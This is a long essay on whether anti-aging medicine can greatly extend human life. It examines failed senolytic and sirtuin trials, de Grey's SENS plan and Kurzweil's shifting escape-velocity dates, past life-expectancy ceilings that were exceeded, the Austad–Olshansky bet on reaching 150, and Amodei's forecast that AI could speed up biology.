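The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. At the highest dose, patients improved by almost exactly as much as those on placebo. Based on the published numbers, the margin of error was about 0.3 points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a small benefit but not a large one. The placebo group improved by a full point, so without a placebo group UBX0101 would have seemed to work at every dose, as Brown-Séquard's extract did to its early users.

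Unity dropped the drug. Its shares fell 67 percent in a day, according to BioCentury's *Unity outlines path forward for anti-aging programs after Phase II osteoarthritis failure* (2020).

### Unity and the field since 2020

The company moved on to eye disease with UBX1325, a senolytic that blocks Bcl-xL, a protein that protects cells from self-destruction. It tested the drug in diabetic macular edema, in which leaking blood vessels swell the center of the retina. UNITY Biotechnology (2025) reported that patients' vision improved about as much as with aflibercept, a standard treatment. The trial still missed its main goal, which was to show that average vision at weeks 20 and 24 was worse than with aflibercept by no more than a set margin. Shareholders voted to dissolve the company in September 2025, according to *Unity Biotechnology stockholders approve company liquidation and dissolution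 plan* (2025). David had thought revenue might begin in 2026.

University researchers have continued with cheaper drugs. The most studied combination is dasatinib, a leukemia drug, and quercetin, a plant compound. In 2024 a Mayo Clinic team published a randomized trial of it in 60 women past menopause. After 20 weeks of intermittent treatment, a blood marker of bone breakdown, the trial's main measure, was no better than in untreated women. Women who seemed to have the most senescent cells may have benefited, but that result came from a small subgroup and needs to be tested in a separate trial. No regulator has approved a senolytic for any disease of aging.

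### A narrow test and a broad claim

Voronoff and Fossel had made forecasts about aging and offered treatments for it. Sirtris and Unity also made forecasts about aging, but they tested treatments for diabetes and sore knees. This made sense because American regulators do not treat aging as an illness, and a trial that measured lifespan would take longer than investors would wait. *Validation of anti‐aging drugs* (2009), a review in the journal Aging, recommended that companies first test an anti-aging drug as a therapy for one chronic disease, because healthy people should not have to risk side effects.

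Investors, however, were paying partly for the broader claim. A drug that slowed aging would outsell anything on the market. Stipp noticed that this prospect gave Westphal a very persuasive pitch to investors, even while he told reporters that Sirtris was not making longevity drugs.

The trials could therefore do little to test the forecasts. Many diabetes drugs lower blood sugar, which is not evidence that they slow aging. Osteoarthritis seldom kills, so even a perfect cure would have added almost nothing to life expectancy. A drug injected into one knee also cannot slow aging in the heart or brain. A successful trial would have encouraged people to believe the larger claim without giving them much reason to, and supporters could still believe it after a failure.

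Investors could make money even if the forecast was wrong. GlaxoSmithKline bought Sirtris for $720 million in 2008, before anyone had shown that Sirtris's drugs treated any disease, so GlaxoSmithKline bore the loss rather than Sirtris's shareholders. But investors who held Unity's shares to the end lost nearly everything.

Sinclair has more recently followed the same plan with cellular reprogramming. Life Biosciences, a company he co-founded, is testing a reprogramming therapy called ER-100 on damaged optic nerves. National Geographic reports that he hopes the method could one day return any cell in the body to an earlier state.

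### What one failed compound proves

After the knee trial, Unity's chief executive, Anirvan Ghosh, said that the evidence linking senescent cells to diseases of aging "remains compelling". This defense is logically sound, because UBX0101 may have killed too few cells, one injection may not have been enough, or worn cartilage may not grow back even when the harmful cells are gone. The company's announcement did not report how many senescent cells the drug had removed from anyone's knee, so the trial does not show whether the drug was too weak or the theory was wrong.

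As a rough calculation, suppose a scientist gives a mechanism a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each drug based on it has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in a phase 2 trial, and if it is wrong, none will succeed. The scientist should lower the estimate to 41 percent after one drug fails and to 26 percent after three fail. Supporters can fairly use the defense after one failure, but it weakens with each further failure.

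The evidence is also weaker for sirtuins than for senescent cells. In direct tests on normal mice, resveratrol did not lengthen their lives. In 2014, scientists at the National Institute on Aging and their colleagues reported that two newer Sirtris compounds, SRT1720 and SRT2104, lengthened the average lives of male mice on an ordinary diet by 9 to 10 percent. That is much less than the 40 percent that a sparse diet can produce, and it suggests that sirtuins have a minor influence on aging rather than controlling it. Sinclair had partly conceded this at the 2009 conference, when he said that sirtuins might not be the most important longevity genes.

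The 2016 mouse result on senescent cells still stands, but no human trial has tested anything like it, which would require clearing these cells from the whole body over a period of years. The main reason for doubt is a 2020 mouse study, in which a French laboratory reported that continually removing cells with high levels of p16 damaged the animals' livers and shortened their healthy lives. Many of those cells lined blood vessels in the liver, and the body replaced them with scar tissue.

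## Longevity escape velocity: de Grey, Kurzweil and their dates

Sirtris and Unity each needed one theory of aging to be right, but the argument for longevity escape velocity depends less on any single treatment. A drug that gave 60-year-olds twenty more years would not have to cure aging, because scientists would have those twenty years to find the next drug. Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist who taught himself biology, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, have done the most to attach dates to this idea.

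### From Campbell to de Grey

John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, made the argument in an April 1949 editorial, "Oh King, Live Forever". He reasoned that science would not have to achieve immortality in one step, because if one discovery kept people alive for a few more decades, they could benefit from the next. Robert Anton Wilson made a similar case in *Next Stop, Immortality* (1978), the article that reported Bjorksten's forecast of 800 years. Wilson told readers in their twenties that insurance tables gave them about 50 more years, but that many scientists thought lifespan could double. Doubling the tables' median of 72.5 years would have kept a 25-year-old reader alive until about 2098, allowing 120 more years of research.

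De Grey expressed the idea as a rate. His 2004 article was partly a response to a radio debate in which Sinclair had told the bioethicist Leon Kass not to worry about extreme lifespans, because medicine could add only about 30 percent. De Grey thought Kass was right to expect more. He argued that a gain of 30 percent would give the first patients about twenty extra years, "an eternity in science", and that researchers could use that time to develop treatments that added another 30 percent. He called the threshold rate "actuarial escape velocity". The more common name, "longevity escape velocity", came from David Gobel, who co-founded the Methuselah Foundation with de Grey to promote longevity research.

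De Grey concluded that people who were already frail when the first treatments arrived would probably live only 20 to 30 years longer than their parents, while people slightly younger would never become frail. If death rates fell by 10 percent a year indefinitely, he wrote, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

De Grey expected much less from drugs that mimic a low-calorie diet. He argued that eating less extends life by about the same number of years in long-lived species as in short-lived ones, rather than by the same percentage, and he estimated that people would gain only two or three years. What happened to Sirtris fits his view better than Sinclair's.

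### Seven kinds of damage

De Grey called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. He argued that the body's normal chemistry causes damage as a side effect, and that people fall ill when too much of it builds up. Doctors could therefore, he thought, keep people healthy by regularly removing the damage, without understanding or changing the chemistry that produces it, much as a mechanic can keep an old car running. He sorted the damage into seven classes and proposed a repair for each.

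| Damage | Proposed repair | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waste between cells, such as the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease | Help the immune system clear it | Approved antibodies remove amyloid and modestly slow the disease |
| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes that can digest it | A related drug has reached early human trials |
| Senescent cells | Kill them | No approved senolytic |
| Stiffening of the material between cells | Break the cross-links | Alagebrium, the leading drug, abandoned in 2009 |
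| Mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy | Put backup copies of 13 genes in the cell's nucleus | Trials of one of the genes against an inherited form of blindness |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Delete the genes for telomerase throughout the body and replace stem cells regularly | Never tried in people |
| Loss of cells | Replace them, mainly with stem cells | Ten of 12 patients in a diabetes trial that Steele cites no longer needed insulin injections |

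Amyloid removal is the best test so far of whether repair restores health. Lecanemab, an antibody that American regulators approved in 2023, removed most of the amyloid from the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The patients still declined over 18 months, though 27 percent more slowly than those on a placebo. Amyloid may be only one cause of the disease, or doctors may have removed it too late, after the neurons had died.

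De Grey's practice of dividing aging into a list of processes has since become common. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a 2025 comparison, describes the most influential later list, the "hallmarks of aging", which biologists published in 2013 to classify the processes that drive decline. Biologists can accept that list without believing that every item on it is reversible.

### De Grey's dates

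In the 2004 article, de Grey predicted that within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year, scientists would probably triple the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal life. He expected this result to cause "pandemonium", as people realized that they might live long enough to benefit. He thought effective treatments for people would probably take at least 25 years and might take 100.

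He made the mouse forecast more concrete in an imagined history he wrote in 2005 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In it, mice treated from the age of two were living to five instead of three by 2015. In his abstract for *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), he wrote that moving from mice to people "might be only a couple of decades" more, which implied a date of about 2035.

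Others often reported the early end of his range. In a 2005 Technology Review profile, *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, the surgeon Sherwin Nuland wrote that de Grey thought he could succeed in as little as 25 years. De Grey's own claims were also becoming bolder. He wrote in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) that the plan could lead to "four-digit lifespans of many people alive today". In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), he estimated that total control of aging would take centuries, but that treatments giving middle-aged people 30 more youthful years were a few decades away and would be enough to reach escape velocity. By the Gompertz law, someone whose body became 30 years younger would have a 93 percent lower risk of dying.

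In 2021 de Grey put the chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036 at 50 percent. His dates for humans have therefore moved only a few years, though the earlier ones were the soonest he thought it possible, and 2036 is the year by which he thought it as likely as not.

The mouse deadline passed in 2014. No treatment begun at two has made mice live to five. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record died in 2003, a week before its fifth birthday, and it lived that long because scientists had disabled one of its genes before it was born. De Grey's prediction also depended on funding of $100 million a year, which he did not get. The SENS Research Foundation, which he co-founded in 2009, typically had only about $5 million a year to spend. But other investors have since spent far more on aging. Altos Labs, which works on cellular reprogramming, opened in 2022 with $3 billion, thirty times the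 yearly sum de Grey had asked for.

### The gerontologists' critique

Twenty-eight researchers on aging replied to de Grey in *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). They called each of his proposals "exceptionally optimistic" given how little anyone knew, and thought some would need decades of work to become useful, if they ever did. They also pointed out that no SENS treatment by itself had been shown to lengthen the life of any organism. Guarente, whose sirtuin theory Sirtris was trying to turn into drugs, was one of the 28.

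De Grey replied in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005) that his critics were judging engineering as if it were science. He wrote that Henry Ford did not warn customers that a car's parts stay still when someone pours burning petrol on them. He added that none of the signatories had attended his recent conference, but that many who had refused to sign had attended.

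The comparison with a car is better than it sounds. Suppose each of the seven classes of damage caused a seventh of all deaths at every age. Repairing one would add less than two years to life expectancy, because people would soon die of the other six. Repairing six would add about 22 years, and death from aging would end only when all seven were repaired. An experiment on a single treatment would therefore show little gain in lifespan even if de Grey were right.

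By the same arithmetic, the plan depends heavily on the list being complete. If the list omitted a kind of damage that caused just 5 percent of deaths at every age, perfect repair of everything else would add about 34 years, and the remaining risk would keep doubling every eight years. The critics could reasonably doubt that the list was complete. *We may have finally found the real cause of ageing* (Taylor, 2026) quotes Alan Cohen, a longevity researcher at Columbia University, as saying that aging may be "a set of thousands of processes" that happen independently. In that case, a list of seven could work only if a few kinds of repair dealt with most of those processes.

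*Why SENS makes sense*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the list needs to cover only the damage that matters within a normal human lifespan. Scientists would develop repairs for later damage while the first patients were still alive. The argument is consistent, but it means that researchers would have to find out what goes wrong at 130, and learn to treat it, in the first people ever to reach that age.

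### The Technology Review challenge

Technology Review said in *Rewriting Life*, a 2005 editorial, that de Grey's claims were "of course" absurd. That July the magazine and the Methuselah Foundation offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on aging who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". Three of the five entries met the rules. One of the three argued that the brain must be limited in how much information it can hold, that tissues lose their structure in ways de Grey had not addressed, and that every large gain in lifespan would reveal new problems.

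The five judges included the geneticist Craig Venter and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. In July 2006 they decided that nobody had won. They thought Preston Estep and colleagues had submitted the best entry, but Venter wrote that it had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, and that SENS's supporters "have not made a compelling case for it". Myhrvold placed SENS in an "antechamber of science", for ideas that nobody can test yet.

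In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), Estep complained that the contest had left the decision to people who were not experts on aging. The rules mattered more than the judges, because a critic could win only by proving that nobody should even discuss the plan. That is much harder than showing that it would probably fail or take far longer than de Grey said. The contest ended in a draw, but the question it judged had little to do with his dates.

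### Testing the treatments together

De Grey eventually tried the experiment that his reply to the gerontologists called for. After leaving the SENS Research Foundation in 2021, he started the LEV Foundation, which in 2023 began a study of 1,000 mice that were already 18 months old. The researchers used four treatments: rapamycin, a drug that slows cell growth; a senolytic; a gene therapy for telomerase; and blood stem cells from young donors. Some groups received one treatment, others three, and one group all four, to show whether the benefits added up.

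The foundation's goal is to add a year to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice treated from that age, half the gain de Grey had forecast in 2004. No group in the first study came close to that goal, and the foundation has planned a second study with more treatments. The first study was still useful because it could have shown that damage repair works much better in combination. But it tested only some of the seven repairs, and rapamycin and the stem cells are not direct repairs of the kind de Grey described. He can still argue that most of the necessary repairs were missing.

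### Kurzweil's moving date

Kurzweil reached the same idea by extrapolating a trend. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and almost half a year per year by 2001. He expected the annual gain to exceed one year within ten years. In *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman advised readers to stay healthy until the new treatments arrived. According to pancakevictim's blog post *Longevity Escape Velocity*, Kurzweil was taking about 80 supplements a day at age 76.

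| When he spoke or wrote | Where | Date for escape velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *The Law of Accelerating Returns* | By 2011 |
| Late 2000s | Interviews, as "about 15 years away" | Early to mid-2020s |
| 2016 | Playboy interview | Around 2029 |
| 2018 | Remarks in Inc. magazine, as 10 to 12 years away | 2028 to 2030 |
| Early 2024 | Joe Rogan's podcast, as described by pancakevictim | 2029 |
| June 2024 | His article in The Economist | 2029 to 2035 |
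| June 2026 | Interview reported by The News International | 2032 |

Between 2001 and 2026 his forecast date for escape velocity moved from 2011 to 2032, a delay of about ten months for every year that passed. Since 2016 it has moved only three years, or less than four months a year. If the date kept slipping at the slower rate, it would arrive in about 2034, and at the faster rate in about 2060. These calculations do not show when escape velocity will arrive, but his recent dates have been fairly stable, so he may soon have a forecast that he cannot postpone without admitting it was wrong.

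Kurzweil's forecast for 2011 was wrong. American life expectancy rose from about 77 to 78.7 over the preceding decade, or two months a year, when he had expected more than twelve. His starting figure, a gain of almost half a year per year, was already too high. His trend also relied on earlier gains that came mostly from saving children, whereas escape velocity depends on how long adults have left to live.

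The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) explains Kurzweil's current reasoning. He expects computers to generate millions of possible treatments for each problem and test them all, with trials on "simulated humans" by 2030 and every possibility covered by 2032. The article also says that after 2032 people will "actively get younger every year". That does not follow, because someone at escape velocity has as many years left as they had a year earlier and can be just as frail.

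Gefen (2026) notes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil still expects people to die from accidents, violence and infections. Gefen adds that most of the treatments now under study are at an early stage and aimed at particular diseases.

The schedule leaves almost no time for setbacks. If simulated trials began in 2030, companies would have two years to find the treatments, make them and get them to enough people to cut death rates by about 8 percent a year. Researchers would also have to know that the simulations were accurate. A simulated body can reproduce only what scientists already know about aging, and they could check its predictions about lifespan only by following real people for decades. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032. In the model population, an 84-year-old whose risk of dying stopped rising would live about 15 more years on average.

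### Steele's version of the case

In November 2026, Steele made a more careful case, with no date and no fixed list of repairs. He pointed out that the average person in the world is about 30 and has more than 40 years left, and that the average person in a rich country is about 40 and has about as long left. He argued that this gives medicine plenty of time to advance before most people now alive grow old, and that each advance need only save them from whatever would kill them next. In a podcast interview that Chace summarized in *Andrew Steele*, he suggested that a cure for aging might cost about $100 billion, and argued for attacking all the hallmarks of aging together.

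Steele gives the example of a child born in the 1950s who is saved by the polio vaccine, avoids a heart attack in the 2000s thanks to statins, and is successfully treated with a new cancer drug in the 2020s. This fairly describes how medicine has lengthened lives, but each rescue adds fewer years than the last. In the model population, someone saved at 5 gains about 75 years on average, compared with about 32 at 50 and about 16 at 70. Escape velocity needs the benefits to grow instead, because each new treatment must protect people whose risk of dying would otherwise be higher than before.

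Steele writes that we gain a couple of months of life expectancy each year, but that figure includes lives saved in youth. Life expectancy at older ages has risen more slowly. An American aged 65 could expect to live another 13.9 years in 1950 and 19.5 in 2023, a gain of about four weeks a year. At constant death rates, a person loses about nine months of life expectancy between the ages of 65 and 66, so medicine has been offsetting about a tenth of the loss.

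Progress would have to accelerate greatly to close the gap. If death rates keep falling by about 1.5 percent a year, a 40-year-old in the model population can expect to live to about 87 instead of 81. If they fall twice as fast, the figure is 95, and if four times as fast, 132. No acceleration close to fourfold has yet appeared in the data, and Steele himself cites evidence that gains in the longest-lived countries are slowing. His argument therefore depends on future technology, including AI, producing an acceleration that past technology did not.

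The evidence that gains from different treatments add up is better than it was in 2005. In 2025 a team that included Linda Partridge, one of the 28 critics of SENS, gave mice rapamycin and trametinib, a cancer drug. Rapamycin alone lengthened their lives by 15 to 20 percent, trametinib alone by 5 to 10 percent, and the two together by about 30 percent. But the mice began treatment as young adults, and laboratory mice mostly die of cancer, which both drugs can slow. A 30 percent gain is also less than a year for a mouse. If de Grey was right that a treatment adds a similar number of years in longer-lived species, not a similar percentage, people would gain far less than the twenty years his argument requires.

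Treatments must also work in people who are already old, or today's adults will not benefit from them. Results in old mice are mixed. Rapamycin begun at 20 months, roughly age 60 in people, lengthened the lives of the longest-lived males by 9 percent and the longest-lived females by 14 percent. The telomerase gene therapy worked about half as well in two-year-old mice as in one-year-olds. In a 2019 study from Cologne, a sparse diet considerably extended the lives of mice that began it early in life but did little for mice that switched to it at two years old.

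Cellular reprogramming may do better, because it is meant for cells that are already old. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in April an ophthalmologist in California injected Sinclair's ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. If his sight improves, that will be evidence that damaged nerve cells can recover in an old person. The trial cannot show whether the treatment extends life, because it reaches only one eye.

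## Forecasts of a limit to life expectancy that proved too low

De Grey and Kurzweil expected too much of medicine, but many respected forecasters have underestimated it. Since the 1920s demographers have repeatedly calculated an upper limit to life expectancy, and some population has often passed it within a few years. Anyone who doubts a new forecast because past optimists were wrong should also consider these underestimates.

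### Ceilings from 1928 to 1990

In 1928 Louis Dublin, the statistician of the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company in New York, estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach with the medicine of his day. Together these rates gave a life expectancy of 64.75 years, when Americans could expect about 57. Dublin ruled out "radical innovations", but life expectancy had already passed his limit in one population before penicillin. In 1921, non-Māori women in New Zealand had a life expectancy of 65.93 years, a figure Dublin did not have.

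In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) collected the ceilings that experts had proposed since Dublin's. Life expectancy exceeded those published up to 1990 an average of five years after publication. The table gives four well-known examples.

| Forecaster and year | Ceiling | First known to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Dublin, 1928 | 64.75 years at birth | New Zealand women, by 1921 |
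| Jean Bourgeois-Pichat, 1978 | 80.3 years at birth for women | Japanese women, 1985 |
| James Fries, 1980 | 85 years at birth | Japanese women, 2002 |
| S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | 35 more years at age 50 | Japanese women, 1996 |

Denham Harman, the American chemist who proposed that reactive molecules called free radicals cause aging, wrote in the early 1990s that the century's rise in life expectancy "has almost reached an end" in developed countries. He gave no figure for the limit in that paper, *A Major National Program Is Needed To Solve The Mysteries Of Aging*. American life expectancy was 74.9 years in 1989. It reached 79 in 2024, according to Fox News' *Longevity researcher shares secrets of the world's 'blue zones'*, so the rise had not ended. It had slowed, as Harman said, to about six weeks a year, from about 20 weeks a year in the first half of the twentieth century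 and nine between the mid-1950s and 1989.

His article was also an appeal for money. If research on separate diseases could add few more years to life expectancy, governments had a reason to pay for research on aging. A low limit could therefore help a scientist seeking funds for aging research, just as forecasters of long lives had an interest in high numbers.

Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, asked how far death rates would have to fall to produce a given life expectancy, whereas Dublin had estimated how low they could go. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) calculated that raising American life expectancy to 85 would require cutting mortality by 55 percent at every age. The Gompertz formula gives a similar figure, 58 percent for a ten-year gain. Curing heart disease, diabetes and cancer would cut mortality by about 75 percent, so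 reaching 85 would mean eliminating most of the deaths from these diseases. The paper called that "highly unlikely". Age-adjusted American death rates have since fallen by a little under a quarter.

The ceiling in the table comes from the same paper, which allowed for an exception if scientists learned to control the rate of aging. Japanese women passed the ceiling within six years without any such discovery. Olshansky judges his forecast by different limits. In *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, the transcript of a discussion held by the American Federation for Aging Research, he described the limit as about 85 for a whole population, 88 for women and 82 for men. By that standard, his forecast has held up far better than Dublin's. Japanese women's life expectancy was 87.1 in 2024, though men in Switzerland and Sweden have narrowly passed 82.

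### A quarter of a year every year

Oeppen and Vaupel's main finding was that the highest life expectancy for women in any country had risen almost linearly since 1840, from a little more than 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. This record rose by 0.243 years, or about three months, per year. For men, it rose by 0.222 years per year.

Record life expectancy kept rising at a steady rate even though the gains came mostly from the young before 1950 and from people over 65 later in the century. A Japanese woman aged 65 could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by about 2000, and her chance of reaching 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. This shift helps to explain why the predicted limits proved too low, since forecasters could see that one source of gains was running out but not where the next would come from.

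Oeppen and Vaupel also argued that a country whose life expectancy levels off is usually just falling behind the leader. Life expectancy in the United States was about ten years below the record in 1900, less than a year below it in 1950 and about five years below it in 2000.

In "Broken Limits to Life Expectancy" (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel suggested that the highest national life expectancy would reach 100 in about six decades if the trend continued, and argued that official forecasts were far too low. Japan's government, for example, had forecast in 1997 that life expectancy would be 82.95 in 2050, but the country passed that figure around 2012.

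Life expectancy has since risen more slowly than their own line. Among Japanese women it rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to 87.5 in 2019, or about 0.15 years per year, and by 2024 it was more than three years below the line. In 2009 the demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé had argued that several lines described the record better than one, with the steepest ending around 1960.

Even if the trend that Oeppen and Vaupel described had held, life expectancy would not reach 150 until about 2270. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has cited the twentieth century's gains in support of a much faster rise, but a continuation of the trend would not produce one. Oeppen and Vaupel wrote that modest yearly gains "will never lead to immortality".

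### Evidence that the rise is slowing

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues tested his old prediction against newer data in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They studied the years from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the eight countries rose by about 6.5 years on average, but in most of the populations the gains slowed, to below 0.2 years per year in the last decade. The team concluded that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100 unless scientists found a way to slow aging.

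Under the Gompertz law, if death rates fall by the same percentage every year, life expectancy rises by the same number of years each decade, however high it already is. The arithmetic therefore does not require gains to slow once most people live long enough for aging to kill them, though Olshansky says they "must". A gain of 0.243 years per year would require mortality to fall by about 2.1 percent a year at every age. It is unclear whether mortality in later life can fall that fast, now that so few deaths among the young are left to prevent.

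The cohort study by Andrade and colleagues suggests that life expectancy will not keep rising at its earlier pace, at least without new kinds of medicine. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The study forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries, using six methods. Four extend the trend in death rates from one calendar year to the next, and two follow each birth cohort directly. All six gave a slower pace, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and none gave any cohort a life expectancy of 100.

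Because methods like these have often underestimated progress, Andrade and colleagues also tested five of them by forecasting the life expectancy of people born between 1919 and 1938, which was already known. Forecasts from the best-known method, Lee–Carter, were 2.4 years too low on average. That error is nearly 80 percent as large as the amount by which the method predicts the next twenty cohorts will fall short of the old trend, which means much of the predicted slowdown could be a mistake. The most accurate method was off by only 0.4 years, or 13 percent of its predicted shortfall.

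Most of the slowdown also does not depend on a forecast. In Switzerland, 70 percent of it comes from smaller gains before age 20, which everyone in the study had already reached. When the researchers assumed that mortality would fall twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy still rose by only 0.32 years per birth year, well below the earlier 0.52. But a method that extends past trends cannot predict the effect of a new kind of treatment, and the researchers accept that a medical breakthrough could make their forecasts wrong.

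### The case for further gains

Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, replied to Olshansky in the same journal with *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*. They agreed that further progress would be difficult, but argued that forecasters should also look at history and at the longest-lived groups within countries.

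*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* covers 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The average gain in life expectancy fell by about half over that period. In the regions with the lowest life expectancy, men gained 129 days a year in the 1990s and 59 in the 2010s. But the highest regional life expectancy for men rose steadily by an average of 82 days a year, almost exactly the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found for men. The highest for women also rose steadily, by 49 days a year, but this was only a little over half the pace they found for women.

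The regions with the highest life expectancy change over time, which weakens this evidence. Western inner London rose from 132nd in male life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019. Some of that rise may have come from healthy, well-paid people moving in, which would raise the region's average without making anyone live longer. Gains have slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s.

Women's risk of dying between 55 and 74 fell by 2.1 percent a year in the 1990s but only 0.7 percent a year in the 2010s, and progress also slowed for men at those ages. Between 75 and 84 the risk kept falling at about 1.4 percent a year. If people were reaching a biological limit, progress should slow first among the oldest. A slowdown in late middle age is more encouraging because it suggests causes such as smoking, drinking and poor diet, which people and governments can change. Women in western Germany, for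 example, took up smoking later than women in many other countries, and its effects probably explain part of their rising mortality.

Forecasts of life expectancy can do harm by being too low or too high. Oeppen and Vaupel warned that low forecasts let politicians put off reforming pensions and lead people to save too little. Olshansky worries instead that insurers and savers are planning for lives of 100 years, which most people will not have. The economist Andrew Scott, who co-wrote *The 100-Year Life*, agreed with him in the AFAR discussion that gains in life expectancy had slowed to about a year per decade and that most people would not reach 100, though he thought as many as 25 percent might.

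### Why the maximum has barely moved

The forecasts that proved too low were limits on life expectancy, not on how long one person can live. The highest age at death has risen much less. Scientific American's *Pushing Life's Limits* describes research by the demographer John Wilmoth, who found that this age had been rising. In Sweden, which has unusually good records, it rose from about 101 in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s, while life expectancy rose by more than 30 years. Japanese women's life expectancy has increased by more than three years since Calment died in 1997, but her record for the longest life still stands.

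Life expectancy and maximum lifespan can diverge because the risk of dying is so high at extreme ages. After 110, it seems to be about one half per year. If so, doubling the number of people who reach 110 raises the expected record by only about one year, because half of them die within a year. Better medicine for people in their sixties and seventies can therefore add years to life expectancy while adding very little to the maximum.

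In 2016 three researchers argued in Nature that the human lifespan had plateaued at about 115. They had fitted one trend to the highest ages at death before 1995 and another to those after it, choosing the break by looking at the data. Loria (2017) reported that Nature had published five rebuttals. The critics were right that so few deaths could not establish a limit, but the record may still rise slowly. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (2021) combines forecasts of how many people will reach 110 with their risk of dying afterwards. It gives a 99 percent chance that somebody will pass 124 by 2100, but only a 13 percent chance that somebody will pass 130.

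### The wager on 150

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad told a reporter that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky bet against him, and on September 15 each put $150 into an investment fund that will pay the winner or his descendants in 2150. Austad wins if somebody born before 2001 reaches 150 with a sound mind, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*, which quotes a 2016 report in Nature.

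According to Mccann, in *Wanna Bet?*, Olshansky thought a person could live to 130, well past the present record, but that 150 was far beyond the reach of any medicine then in prospect. His forecasts of average life expectancy have been at worst slightly too low, and nobody has yet come near 130.

To win the bet, Austad needs a treatment that slows or reverses aging in people who are already adults today. Growth in the number of old people would not be enough. If the risk of dying after 110 stays at one half per year, the number of people reaching 110 would have to double 28 times, to about 270 million times its current level, to raise the expected record from 122 to 150.

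Both men doubled their stakes in 2016. Austad pointed to drugs such as rapamycin that lengthen animals' lives, and to a planned trial of the diabetes drug metformin against aging. The trial was supposed to start soon but still lacked most of its funding years later. Olshansky also expected a major breakthrough in his lifetime, but thought it would come too late for anyone born before 2001. After Olshansky's 2024 paper, Austad said that each of them was still convinced he would win.

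By 2016 the original $300 had grown to $1,275. The two men now call it a billion-dollar wager, though the money would need more than a century of good returns to reach that amount. The president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science is to pick a panel of three scientists, who will name the winner on January 1, 2150.

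## The claim that AI will double the human lifespan

To win his bet, Austad needs somebody to find a treatment that slows or reverses aging in adults living now. Dario Amodei thinks artificial intelligence could find one within a few years of becoming good enough. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150, among the results he expects. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI, and he sets out his reasoning step by step, which makes it easier to test. He also warns that everything he wrote "could very easily be wrong".

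### From powerful AI to 150 years

The period in Amodei's forecast begins when "powerful AI" exists. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, order materials and direct laboratory robots. Millions of copies would run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

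He then claims that very few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

He argues that such discoveries would come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. The projects behind them were often small and poorly funded, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money. Because most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, AI scientists could work on many at once.

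At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He says life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so doubling it again with another century of progress would be "on trend". He adds that people might then reach escape velocity, the threshold Kurzweil expects in 2032, but that biology might not allow it.

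### The limits Amodei concedes

Amodei does not expect a superior intelligence to transform the world in days. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data on the body are scarce, and its chemistry is so interconnected that researchers struggle to change one part without disturbing others. Laws and habits slow progress further. He compares the situation to that of an air force short of planes, which gains little from training more pilots.

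He thinks these limits will weaken over time, because AI would do the whole job of a biologist instead of only analyzing data that people had collected. It could invent better ways to measure and so produce better data. Tools such as CRISPR also let researchers change one thing precisely without understanding everything around it. Experiments would still take time, but laboratories could run many side by side.

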